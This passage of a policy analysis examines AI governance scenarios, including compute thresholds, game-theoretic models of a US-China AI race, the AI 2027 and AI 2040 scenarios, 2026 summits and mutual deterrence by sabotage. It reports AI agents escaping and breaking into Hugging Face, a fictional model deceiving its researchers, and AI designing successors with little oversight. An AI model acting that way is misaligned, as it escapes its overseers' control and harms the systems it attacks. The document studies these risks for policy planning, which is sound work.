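where parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and tokens are fragments of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, which it had built from V3 with relatively little extra training. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models in the world, on several tests of mathematics and programming.

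R1 does well partly because it reasons at length before answering, which uses computing power at inference, when people run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. The main limit is that many methods stop helping after a certain point, so a model as old as GPT-4 might make little use of 100,000 times more inference. One suggested remedy is a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning.

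Regulators have been slow to adopt anything like this. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It also lists other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. It still describes thresholds as useful for picking out models that need a closer look. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but only if someone notices the model first.

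### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The data centres lost 40 of the votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). This was probably the most forceful action American voters had ever taken on AI, but almost none of it concerned what AI models can do.

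Voters had other reasons for opposing data centres. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) describes worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. In Texas, a sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser quoted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) said that rural voters had noticed this money going to data centres while their schools closed.

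These voters may be aiming accurately at what they care about. A town that doesn't want a large industrial site next to its houses can vote to keep it out. Lower electricity bills are less certain, because a company can build in the next town and draw power from the same grid. The measures will probably do little about dangerous AI models, because a company can train them almost anywhere.

They also divert little effort from AI safety. A town can't test a frontier model, and its referendum takes no resources from federal testers. Diversion is more likely in Congress or a state legislature, where a month spent on electricity tariffs leaves less time for other issues. But a legislator who wins votes by opposing data centres may also become more willing to regulate the companies that use them.

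### Who decides what is wrong

Whether any of this is "wrong" depends on one's view of the risks. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans, audits and a way to shut models down, all aimed at catastrophes such as mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. Developers would also have kept some responsibility for versions of their models that other people had cheaply modified. The scores below are guesses at how three groups would rate the bill's aim.

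| Group | Likely view of the bill | Aim | Effect at c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | right danger, but far too weak to stop superintelligence | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Advocates of open models | discourages companies from sharing models | −0.5 | −0.40 |
| Civil-rights groups | doesn't touch biased hiring, lending or policing | 0 | 0 |

MIRI, whose researchers Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt, would like a more capable regulator here, but might worry that a weak law would make people feel safer than they are. Civil-rights groups would rather the same inspectors worked on discrimination.

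Advocates of open models would want a less capable regulator, because they think wide access spreads power and helps defenders. They can point to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face investigated it with a downloadable Chinese model because more restricted American models were less useful. But an attacker could download the same model.

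Despite this disagreement, not every judgement about aim is arbitrary, because people can tell whether a rule achieves its own purpose without a theory of superintelligence. All three groups could agree that New York's hiring law does little about discrimination, whether or not they consider hiring the most urgent problem.

### Starting from the goal

A fairer test is to state a rule's goal in terms its supporters would accept, then ask whether enforcement serves it. The law professor Cary Coglianese distinguishes between what a regulator does, how companies respond, and whether the original problem gets better. He considers the last almost always the best measure of success, according to *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*.

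The number of rules is a poor measure of governance. Drawing on the 2026 AI Index, Fudan University notes that the number of AI-related regulations in the United States rose from one in 2016 to 25 in 2023 and doubled in 2024. Documented AI incidents kept rising, and the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40. Incidents would probably have risen anyway as more people used AI, so this doesn't show that the rules failed.

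| Measure | Stated goal | What enforcement changes | Does it serve the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2025 standard | keep illegal and harmful content out of AI services | what chatbots will say | largely |
| Michigan power order | avoid summer shortages | how long a coal plant runs | probably |
| New York hiring law | less discrimination | what some employers publish | little sign of it |
| EU compute threshold | find models that pose systemic risk | which developers have extra duties | partly |
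| Data centre votes | local control and lower bills | where companies can build | yes for control, doubtful for bills |

China's standard does well on this test even though many people find political censorship abhorrent. The test doesn't measure whether a goal is good, nor should it. It also works badly when a government hides its real goal or gives a law several conflicting goals. For each scenario, planners should therefore record the goal that enforcement actually serves, in a few words such as "political control" or "a lead over China", and how well enforcement serves it, so that readers can choose their own value of a.

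### Why scenario sets leave these futures out

Scenario writers have understandable reasons for leaving out misdirected governance. The aims of governance have no natural order from low to high, so they are awkward to use as an axis. A group that shares one view of the risks may also assume that any strong government would share it. In a government office, few ministers want to publish a future in which their own regulator works hard at the wrong task. The Government Office for Science avoids this problem by leaving British policy out of its scenarios.

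Among the scenario sets built with the methods compared earlier, Barnett and Scher's "US National Project" comes closest to showing strong governance aimed at the wrong thing. In it, a powerful government makes several risks worse by racing, but the scenario covers only acceleration. None of those sets has a scenario centered on a well-staffed regulator that enforces a badly chosen threshold, or on one that collects thousands of audits without changing how companies behave.

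Such a scenario would be easy to add. Suppose that by 2030 a country has 500 AI inspectors and a good record of fining companies, but nearly all its cases concern chatbots that insult people or defame politicians. A developer then trains a model that can disable a power grid, and the inspectors never test for it. Hiring 200 more inspectors would look helpful in most published scenarios, but it would achieve little in this one unless the government also changed what inspectors test for.

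## Race versus cooperation as the organizing frame

A government can also aim its AI policy at beating another country. Scenario writers often put this race at one end of an axis and cooperation at the other, with the United States and China as the only players. They usually justify this framing with game theory, which studies what each player should do given what the others might do. Small changes in the models' assumptions can turn a race that neither side can leave into one that both could call off.

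### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

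A team values its own successful AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is high, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

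Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but this matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

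Adding more teams reduces safety. A team with nine rivals will probably lose, so its own recklessness is unlikely to matter, but it gains as much from getting ahead as it would with fewer rivals.

Information can raise the risk too. The table gives the chance of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
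| everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everything, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions, but if e is 1, a leader only 0.1 ahead cuts its safety to 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times out of ten. A team that can't see how close its rivals are has to set one safety level for all these cases, and it chooses a more cautious one.

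Both results have exceptions. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats several others. For example, with e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can also be safer if teams know everybody's capability than if they know only their own.

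This model describes well how competition erodes safety, but its teams have no way to make an agreement, so it can't help a planner judge whether the competitors could stop racing.

### When accelerating is the best choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, reduced the problem to two countries and one decision. Each country develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The game has four quantities:

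- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when its rival accelerates. It is below 0.5.
- c is the cost to both countries if either accelerates, for instance from an uncontrolled AI, a new weapon or a war.

Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. If the rival has already accelerated, both countries will pay c anyway, so accelerating always helps. It is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does when

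(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The left side is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so the outcome depends on whether c is above or below 20.

| | Payoffs at c = 10 | Payoffs at c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 70 for it, 30 for the other | 50 for it, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

At c = 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that accelerates gets 70 instead of 60 if its rival is careful, and 50 instead of 30 if its rival also accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if they had been careful.

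At c = 30, a country does better by holding back if its rival also holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag if both wait for it. Either can leave to catch a rabbit alone, but each would rather have a share of the stag. Mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by racing alone. Mutual racing is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 30 by racing too and only 10 by holding back.

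With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 67% at c = 30 and 20% at c = 100, so the two sides need less trust in each other when both believe racing is more dangerous.

### The option of not building

AGI arrives in every version of the RAND game, so cooperation means only a more careful pace. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, adds the option of not building superintelligence at all. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and a disaster is worth D, a negative number. If neither side builds, both get 0. If q is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, a country that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W + qD. It does better to hold back along with its rival when

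q > W/(W + |D|)

If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, restraint is stable when q is above 10%. The threshold reaches 50% only if a disaster would be no worse than winning would be good. The essay uses this to answer the common claim that only people who think doom is more likely than not should expect a treaty to hold, and notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

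Presidents and party leaders would have to sign the treaty, however, so their risk estimates matter more than those of chief executives. Both sides' estimates also have to be above the threshold. If one leader puts the risk at 2%, that leader will build, and the other side will then prefer to build too. One reader of the essay added that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more than these examples assume.

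The best argument that the race is a prisoner's dilemma is that governments' fear of AI and their ambition for it rise together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes, wrote in 2024 that governments convinced enough to take the danger seriously would also realise that being months behind could mean being behind for good. In the RAND example, if new evidence of AI's power triples c from 10 to 30 but also doubles A to 200, the gain from accelerating becomes 0.25 × 180 = 45, and racing is again the best choice whatever the rival does.

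The prize may also be smaller than it looks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. If A were only 50, the gain from accelerating would be 7.5, and even a cost of 10 would make restraint stable. Much of the disagreement about racing is about A and c, which nobody has measured.

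### Repeated play and sabotage

Countries can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a game with many rounds that ends when somebody builds AGI. Until then, each country earns ordinary returns from AI. In the simplest version, both fix their pace at the start. If c is 10 and AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if careful development earns at least 10 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 10%, it has to earn only about 1.1 more. So restraint gets harder as AGI seems closer, which is when it would matter most.

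Careful development probably doesn't earn more than faster development, since companies make money by releasing better models sooner. But countries may still hold back if they can respond to each other's choices. Each can promise to accelerate permanently once the other does. When AGI is unlikely in any one round, this threat can sustain restraint as long as mutual restraint earns more than mutual acceleration, which is a weaker requirement, and each country can detect when the other cheats.

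*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is gloomier. In its one-shot game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs, and each makes the competition worse. Root finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading, but only after including risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

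Repeated interaction between two rivals can help in one RAND paper but makes things worse in the other, so planners shouldn't assume that rivals will learn restraint from years of dealing with each other. In both papers, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile.

### Two endings and a plan

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story about the race, working one period at a time by asking what would happen next. They finished the racing ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. In the racing ending, an American company keeps using a model that its own researchers suspect of deceiving them, because a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the more hopeful branch, the company stops to build a safer model.

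The two endings of AI 2027 contrast a leader that uses some of its lead to work on safety with one that doesn't. They don't contrast a race with cooperation, because the United States is still trying to stay ahead of China in the hopeful branch. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the story ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

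The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the group would like to happen instead. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First look* quotes it, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains how the deal would work:

- The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace about 98.5% of existing ones through sales records and visible data centres.
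- They move these chips to sites where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing.
- They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts while they work on alignment.

The plan assumes that each country will cheat as much as it can. The group calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the deal collapsed, each side could also destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it. Some would have built-in kill switches. Others would be in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada), so that destroying them would be less likely to start a war.

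China agrees to the deal partly because it shares American worries about moving too fast and partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States agrees because the scenario assumes its leaders are wise. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it stipulates the political change that the policy needs. The objection is fair when applied to the American decision. But the scenario does test whether the deal could survive a dishonest partner, which a president who wanted such a deal would need to know.

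The group doesn't expect Plan A to happen. 80,000 Hours gives the group's odds for this plan or something like it as 5–20%. Friedman reports odds of 3–15% from individual authors, and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have criticised the plan because they don't believe superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. In the RAND game, they would set c low, which would make racing the sensible choice.

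Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. If he is right, the United States could be careful and still have a good chance of being first. In the RAND example, raising x from 0.25 to 0.45 cuts the gain from accelerating from 20 to 4, so restraint becomes stable even at c = 10. The approach works only while Chinese developers mostly follow American ones, and a long American pause would give them time to learn to lead.

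Role-play exercises can build in the race more firmly than a written story does. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies investing in research towards transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 sessions and found that races were destabilising and that players often reached international agreements, though these weren't always robust. The agreements are the more informative result because the setup pushed players towards racing. The sessions can't show whether real governments would enter such a race, since the game starts every player in one.

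### Whether China is racing to AGI

Many Americans assume that China is trying to reach AGI first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else. If China isn't already racing to build AGI, such a programme could prompt it to start.

There is good evidence that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has said AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said the same of Alibaba in 2025. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Chinese models are now close behind American ones.

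The evidence about the Chinese government's own priorities points more towards spreading AI through the economy. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for over 70% adoption of AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may be more interested in using frontier models widely than in developing them. Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years was large for China, but Google's parent company spent more in 2025 alone. China's reported refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip in early 2026 is also consistent with this priority, since a government in an all-out race would probably have accepted the chip.

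Each of these points has another explanation. China may spend less because export controls leave it fewer chips to buy, and it may refuse American chips in order to support its own chipmakers, which would help it in a long race. A secret state project would also leave little public evidence.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. Such talk encourages governments to neglect safety and treat other countries' researchers as enemies, and it can bring about the race it describes. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to the supposed contest between the United States and China for superintelligence.

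The United States and China compete over AI, but a small gap in model quality doesn't show that Beijing is aiming for superintelligence. A government content to copy American breakthroughs would also stay close behind. The public evidence best fits the view that several Chinese companies want AGI, while the state cares more about adopting AI and making its own chips.

Even open acceleration by China wouldn't show that it prefers a race to mutual restraint. Suppose China expects to copy whatever the United States builds, so being first is worth 50 to it and being second 40. With x at 0.25 and c at 10, its gain from accelerating is 2.5, and it would hold back if the United States did. But the United States, with payoffs of 100 and 20, accelerates regardless, and China's best response is then to accelerate too. An American analyst would see both countries racing and might wrongly conclude that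 China had wanted to race all along.

Sullivan and Feldman are therefore right to make China's strategy an axis of their scenarios instead of a premise. That strategy can also change quickly. In *AI 2027*, China's leader avoids a big push until mid-2026, when the country has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and is six months behind. He then starts to nationalise AI research. China's actual industry still consisted of dozens of competing firms by late 2026, but a set of scenarios for 2030 should include both possibilities.

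### The case that rivalry can help

*Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* (2026), published by the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, argues that two equal powers may be safer than one dominant power. The United States used nuclear weapons only when no other country had them. Once the Soviet Union caught up, the threat of mutual destruction prevented their use, and the two rivals later supported the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspections. Parity in AI could likewise give the United States and China a reason to accept common rules, which have little chance of working unless both countries take part.

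This argument supports parity more than rivalry, since two countries could in principle be equal and friendly. It is plausible as an account of bargaining, because a country far behind may refuse a deal that locks in its disadvantage, and a country far ahead may see no need for one. But a close race is also where the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model cuts safety the most. Parity could therefore make an agreement more likely while raising the risk of an accident before it is reached. The nuclear precedent includes the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the programme itself raises the concern that effective AI governance may come only after a major crisis.

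Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about whether speed is dangerous in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is the period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and may fight over a misunderstanding. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union's uncertainty about each other contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period, provided governments could follow that progress through published tests and data on computing power. AGI could then help them simulate a crisis and see how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

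Brundage replies that fast competition is itself the danger because developers cut corners. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do. Companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months, but outside testers now typically get a few days to a few weeks to test them. He accepts that better procedures explain some of this change, but not all of it.

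Their timelines explain much of the disagreement. Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a long and dangerous wait. Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. As of late 2026, Kreps's estimate looks much too long. If the uncertain period will last only a few more years, speeding up shortens it only a little and leaves less time for safety work.

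Kreps's case for transparency is stronger than her case for speed, even though it seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises risk. The two arguments concern different dangers. If both governments know exactly how close the race is, they are less likely to start a war by mistake, but their developers have more reason to rush. An agreement on pace would ease this conflict, because each side could use the same information to check that the other was complying. Kreps accepts that a country that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, so she suggests small, verifiable steps.

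### Choices that the two poles hide

Framing the choice as a race or a treaty leaves out several other policies. For example, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whatever path AGI took. This policy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down, and it would be useful whether or not China was racing.

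A country can also prepare to slow down without deciding to. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. The government could develop ways to inspect data centres now, whether or not it ever negotiates. On a single axis from race to cooperation, this looks like no change because the country is still racing, but having those inspection methods would make a later agreement much easier to reach.

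Treating each country as one player is another simplification. American companies race against each other as well as against China, and a treaty between governments would not by itself make those companies friendlier to each other. A company can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed its next training run.

Cooperation is not always good for everyone else, either. Plan A would give the United States and China joint control of nearly all the world's AI chips, while other countries would be observers with little say. In the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards to make military AI systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Members would still compete in most other ways. A country outside the cartel might be safer from war but still resent paying more for AI.

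Planners who want to keep a race in their scenarios could replace the single axis with two questions from the models: whether leaders think being first is worth the shared danger, and whether each country can check what the other is doing.

| | Countries can't check each other | Countries can check each other |
|---|---|---|
| Being first seems worth the danger | both accelerate | both accelerate, unless the threat of later punishment deters them |
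| The danger seems to outweigh being first | both may accelerate out of fear | both can hold to a slower pace |

A race can occur in three of the four cells, but the races call for different policies. If two governments accelerate only out of fear, inspectors and shared data could be enough to end the race. If both think the prize is worth the danger, inspectors would mostly confirm that the other side was racing too, and money would be better spent on finding out how large the danger and the prize are.

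## Managed rivalry, mutual deterrence and armed conflict

Scenario sets that include only a race and a treaty omit at least three other ways the United States and China might deal with each other's AI. In managed rivalry, they keep competing but also keep talking and agree on small limits. Under mutual deterrence, neither bids for AI dominance because the other would sabotage the attempt. In armed conflict, one uses force over AI or something connected to it, such as Taiwan. Relations in late 2026 fit managed rivalry best. The two presidents met three times between May and November and discussed AI each time, while their governments kept trying to hold each other back.

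### Three summits in one year

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began under President Biden. Diplomats met in Geneva in May 2024 without reaching an agreement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by this, with Washington advertising a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine. On AI, the presidents told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). In Fudan University's view, the meeting had helped to bring AI into a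 more pragmatic dialogue, and the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

The rivalry between the United States and China did not ease ahead of Trump's Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that the State Department had just sanctioned three Chinese firms over satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

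Xi came to Washington in late September. According to a White House fact sheet cited by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the two sides would call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. They would also hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for "SI incidents", which some people compared to the Cold War hotline. Both governments confirmed the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

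Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The new vocabulary makes this even less clear, because researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, while the two governments now use nearly the same word for all AI. An "SI incident" could therefore be an escaped agent or a faulty chatbot.

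The September summit also showed how little Washington wanted from such talks. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. A year earlier, Kratsios had told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to impose central control over AI. The administration is willing to make arrangements with Beijing but not to accept global rules.

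The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the main result on television the next day, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. These rules differ, because if an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones picks the targets, the attack satisfies the second rule but perhaps not the first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.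 The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but much easier to interpret.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and says the presidents discussed superintelligence without defining it. Bessent's account deserves more weight than the phrase "minimum guardrails" because it is more specific and he was on the trip. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The presidents were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

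### What keeps managed rivalry going

Two rivals can enter a managed rivalry without trusting each other. Each has to expect the competition to continue without a quick win, and to fear a misunderstanding more than it resents listening to the other side. It also helps if each can hurt the other in trade. China's control of rare earths and America's control of advanced chips gave both presidents a reason to protect their tariff truce, and AI talks could take place alongside the trade negotiations.

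Managed rivalry is stable partly because it requires few concessions. Neither government has given up any chips, models or weapons. Tsinghua University recommended this approach in May, arguing that sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic and that practical cooperation can build trust in small steps. It cited Cold War hotlines and arms control.

The 2026 agreements lack rules for preventing and reviewing incidents, which the American and Soviet navies had during the Cold War. In 1972 the two navies agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other, including a ban on simulated attacks, and their officers met every year to review violations. An AI version would need a similar list, which might cover an agent that escapes and attacks computers in the other country, or the theft of a model that can break into power grids. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging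 Face, a company based in America. If they had broken into Alibaba instead, the United States would have had no agreed way to show that this was an accident.

A communication channel also works only if both sides answer it. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. It declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Because China has cut off communication in protest, an AI channel could easily fail in the crisis where it would be most useful. An automatic duty to report certain incidents within a day might survive better than a hotline that either side can ignore.

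Nothing agreed in 2026 slows either country's AI development, so critics could say with some justification that the summits only make the race look respectable. But analysts quoted by CBS News thought the steps mattered because they created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating, and avoiding an accidental war is valuable even if neither side slows down. Managed rivalry can end in a treaty if the working groups move on to limits that each side can check. It can also end in a crisis, either over Taiwan or because one country seems about to build AI that would make the other's cooperation unnecessary.

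Most scenario sets would not capture any of this. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' 20-party test for an agreement would produce the same result for 2026 as for a year in which the two presidents never spoke.

### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues gave mutual deterrence its best-known form in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. The argument has five steps:

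1. A state sees that a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival might control it and dominate everybody else, or lose control of it and endanger everybody.
2. Both outcomes threaten the state's survival, so it wants to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. The state has many ways to do so. It can begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider corrupt a training run. It can move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missiles.
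4. The rival can't fully protect its project. Large data centres are easy to find, depend on outside power and employ many people, and moving them underground would take years.
5. The rival knows all this and doesn't make the bid.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already in roughly this position, whether or not they recognise it, and propose measures to make it safer. Governments would tell each other which acts would bring which response, so that a cyberattack didn't lead straight to a war. They would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They could also allow inspections to show that they weren't preparing a bid for dominance. The standoff is meant to give governments time to work out a more durable arrangement.

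Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD) than its name suggests. A state can wait under MAD because it threatens to punish an attack after it happens, whereas a state that waits too long under MAIM loses permanently, so it has a reason to strike while it is still unsure what its rival is doing. MAIM also requires both sides to tolerate some sabotage. It would cause a war rather than prevent one if the United States responded to a damaged data centre by bombing a Chinese one.

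### Whether the threat would hold

The argument holds only if each side can see what the other is doing, projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, and both sides know which acts would provoke it.

Visibility is the easiest to overestimate. A satellite can show a data centre under construction, but not whether a company is using the chips inside to serve customers or to develop its next model. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are sceptical of the nuclear parallel partly for this reason in their critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A government with spies inside the rival company would see much more. But a threat deters best when the rival knows it can't hide, and the rival might not know how much the spies saw.

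It is also uncertain how vulnerable AI projects are to attack. A missile can destroy a building, but if copies of the model exist elsewhere, the developer loses computing power and time but keeps most of what it has learned. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. Sabotage that causes a three-month delay has to be repeated every three months, and the victim learns from each attack how to defend itself.

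MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, identifies a key assumption about red lines, which is that there is some level of AI progress that other states can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than people. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with little human oversight. Events in late 2026 suggest that the start of one would be hard to notice. Anthropic has publicly said that it may be about to pass its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of research, but a rival looking for a red line would have seen a gradual change in how programmers work. An earlier red line, such as a limit on the size of training runs, would be easier to check but would forbid much ordinary business.

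MIRI does not object to force as such. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for a treaty whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But treaty members would have agreed on the limit beforehand, and the target would know why it was being attacked, whereas without a treaty each state decides alone when its rival has gone too far. This is one reason to take seriously the high risk of war that Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, assign to their "Threat of Sabotage" scenario.

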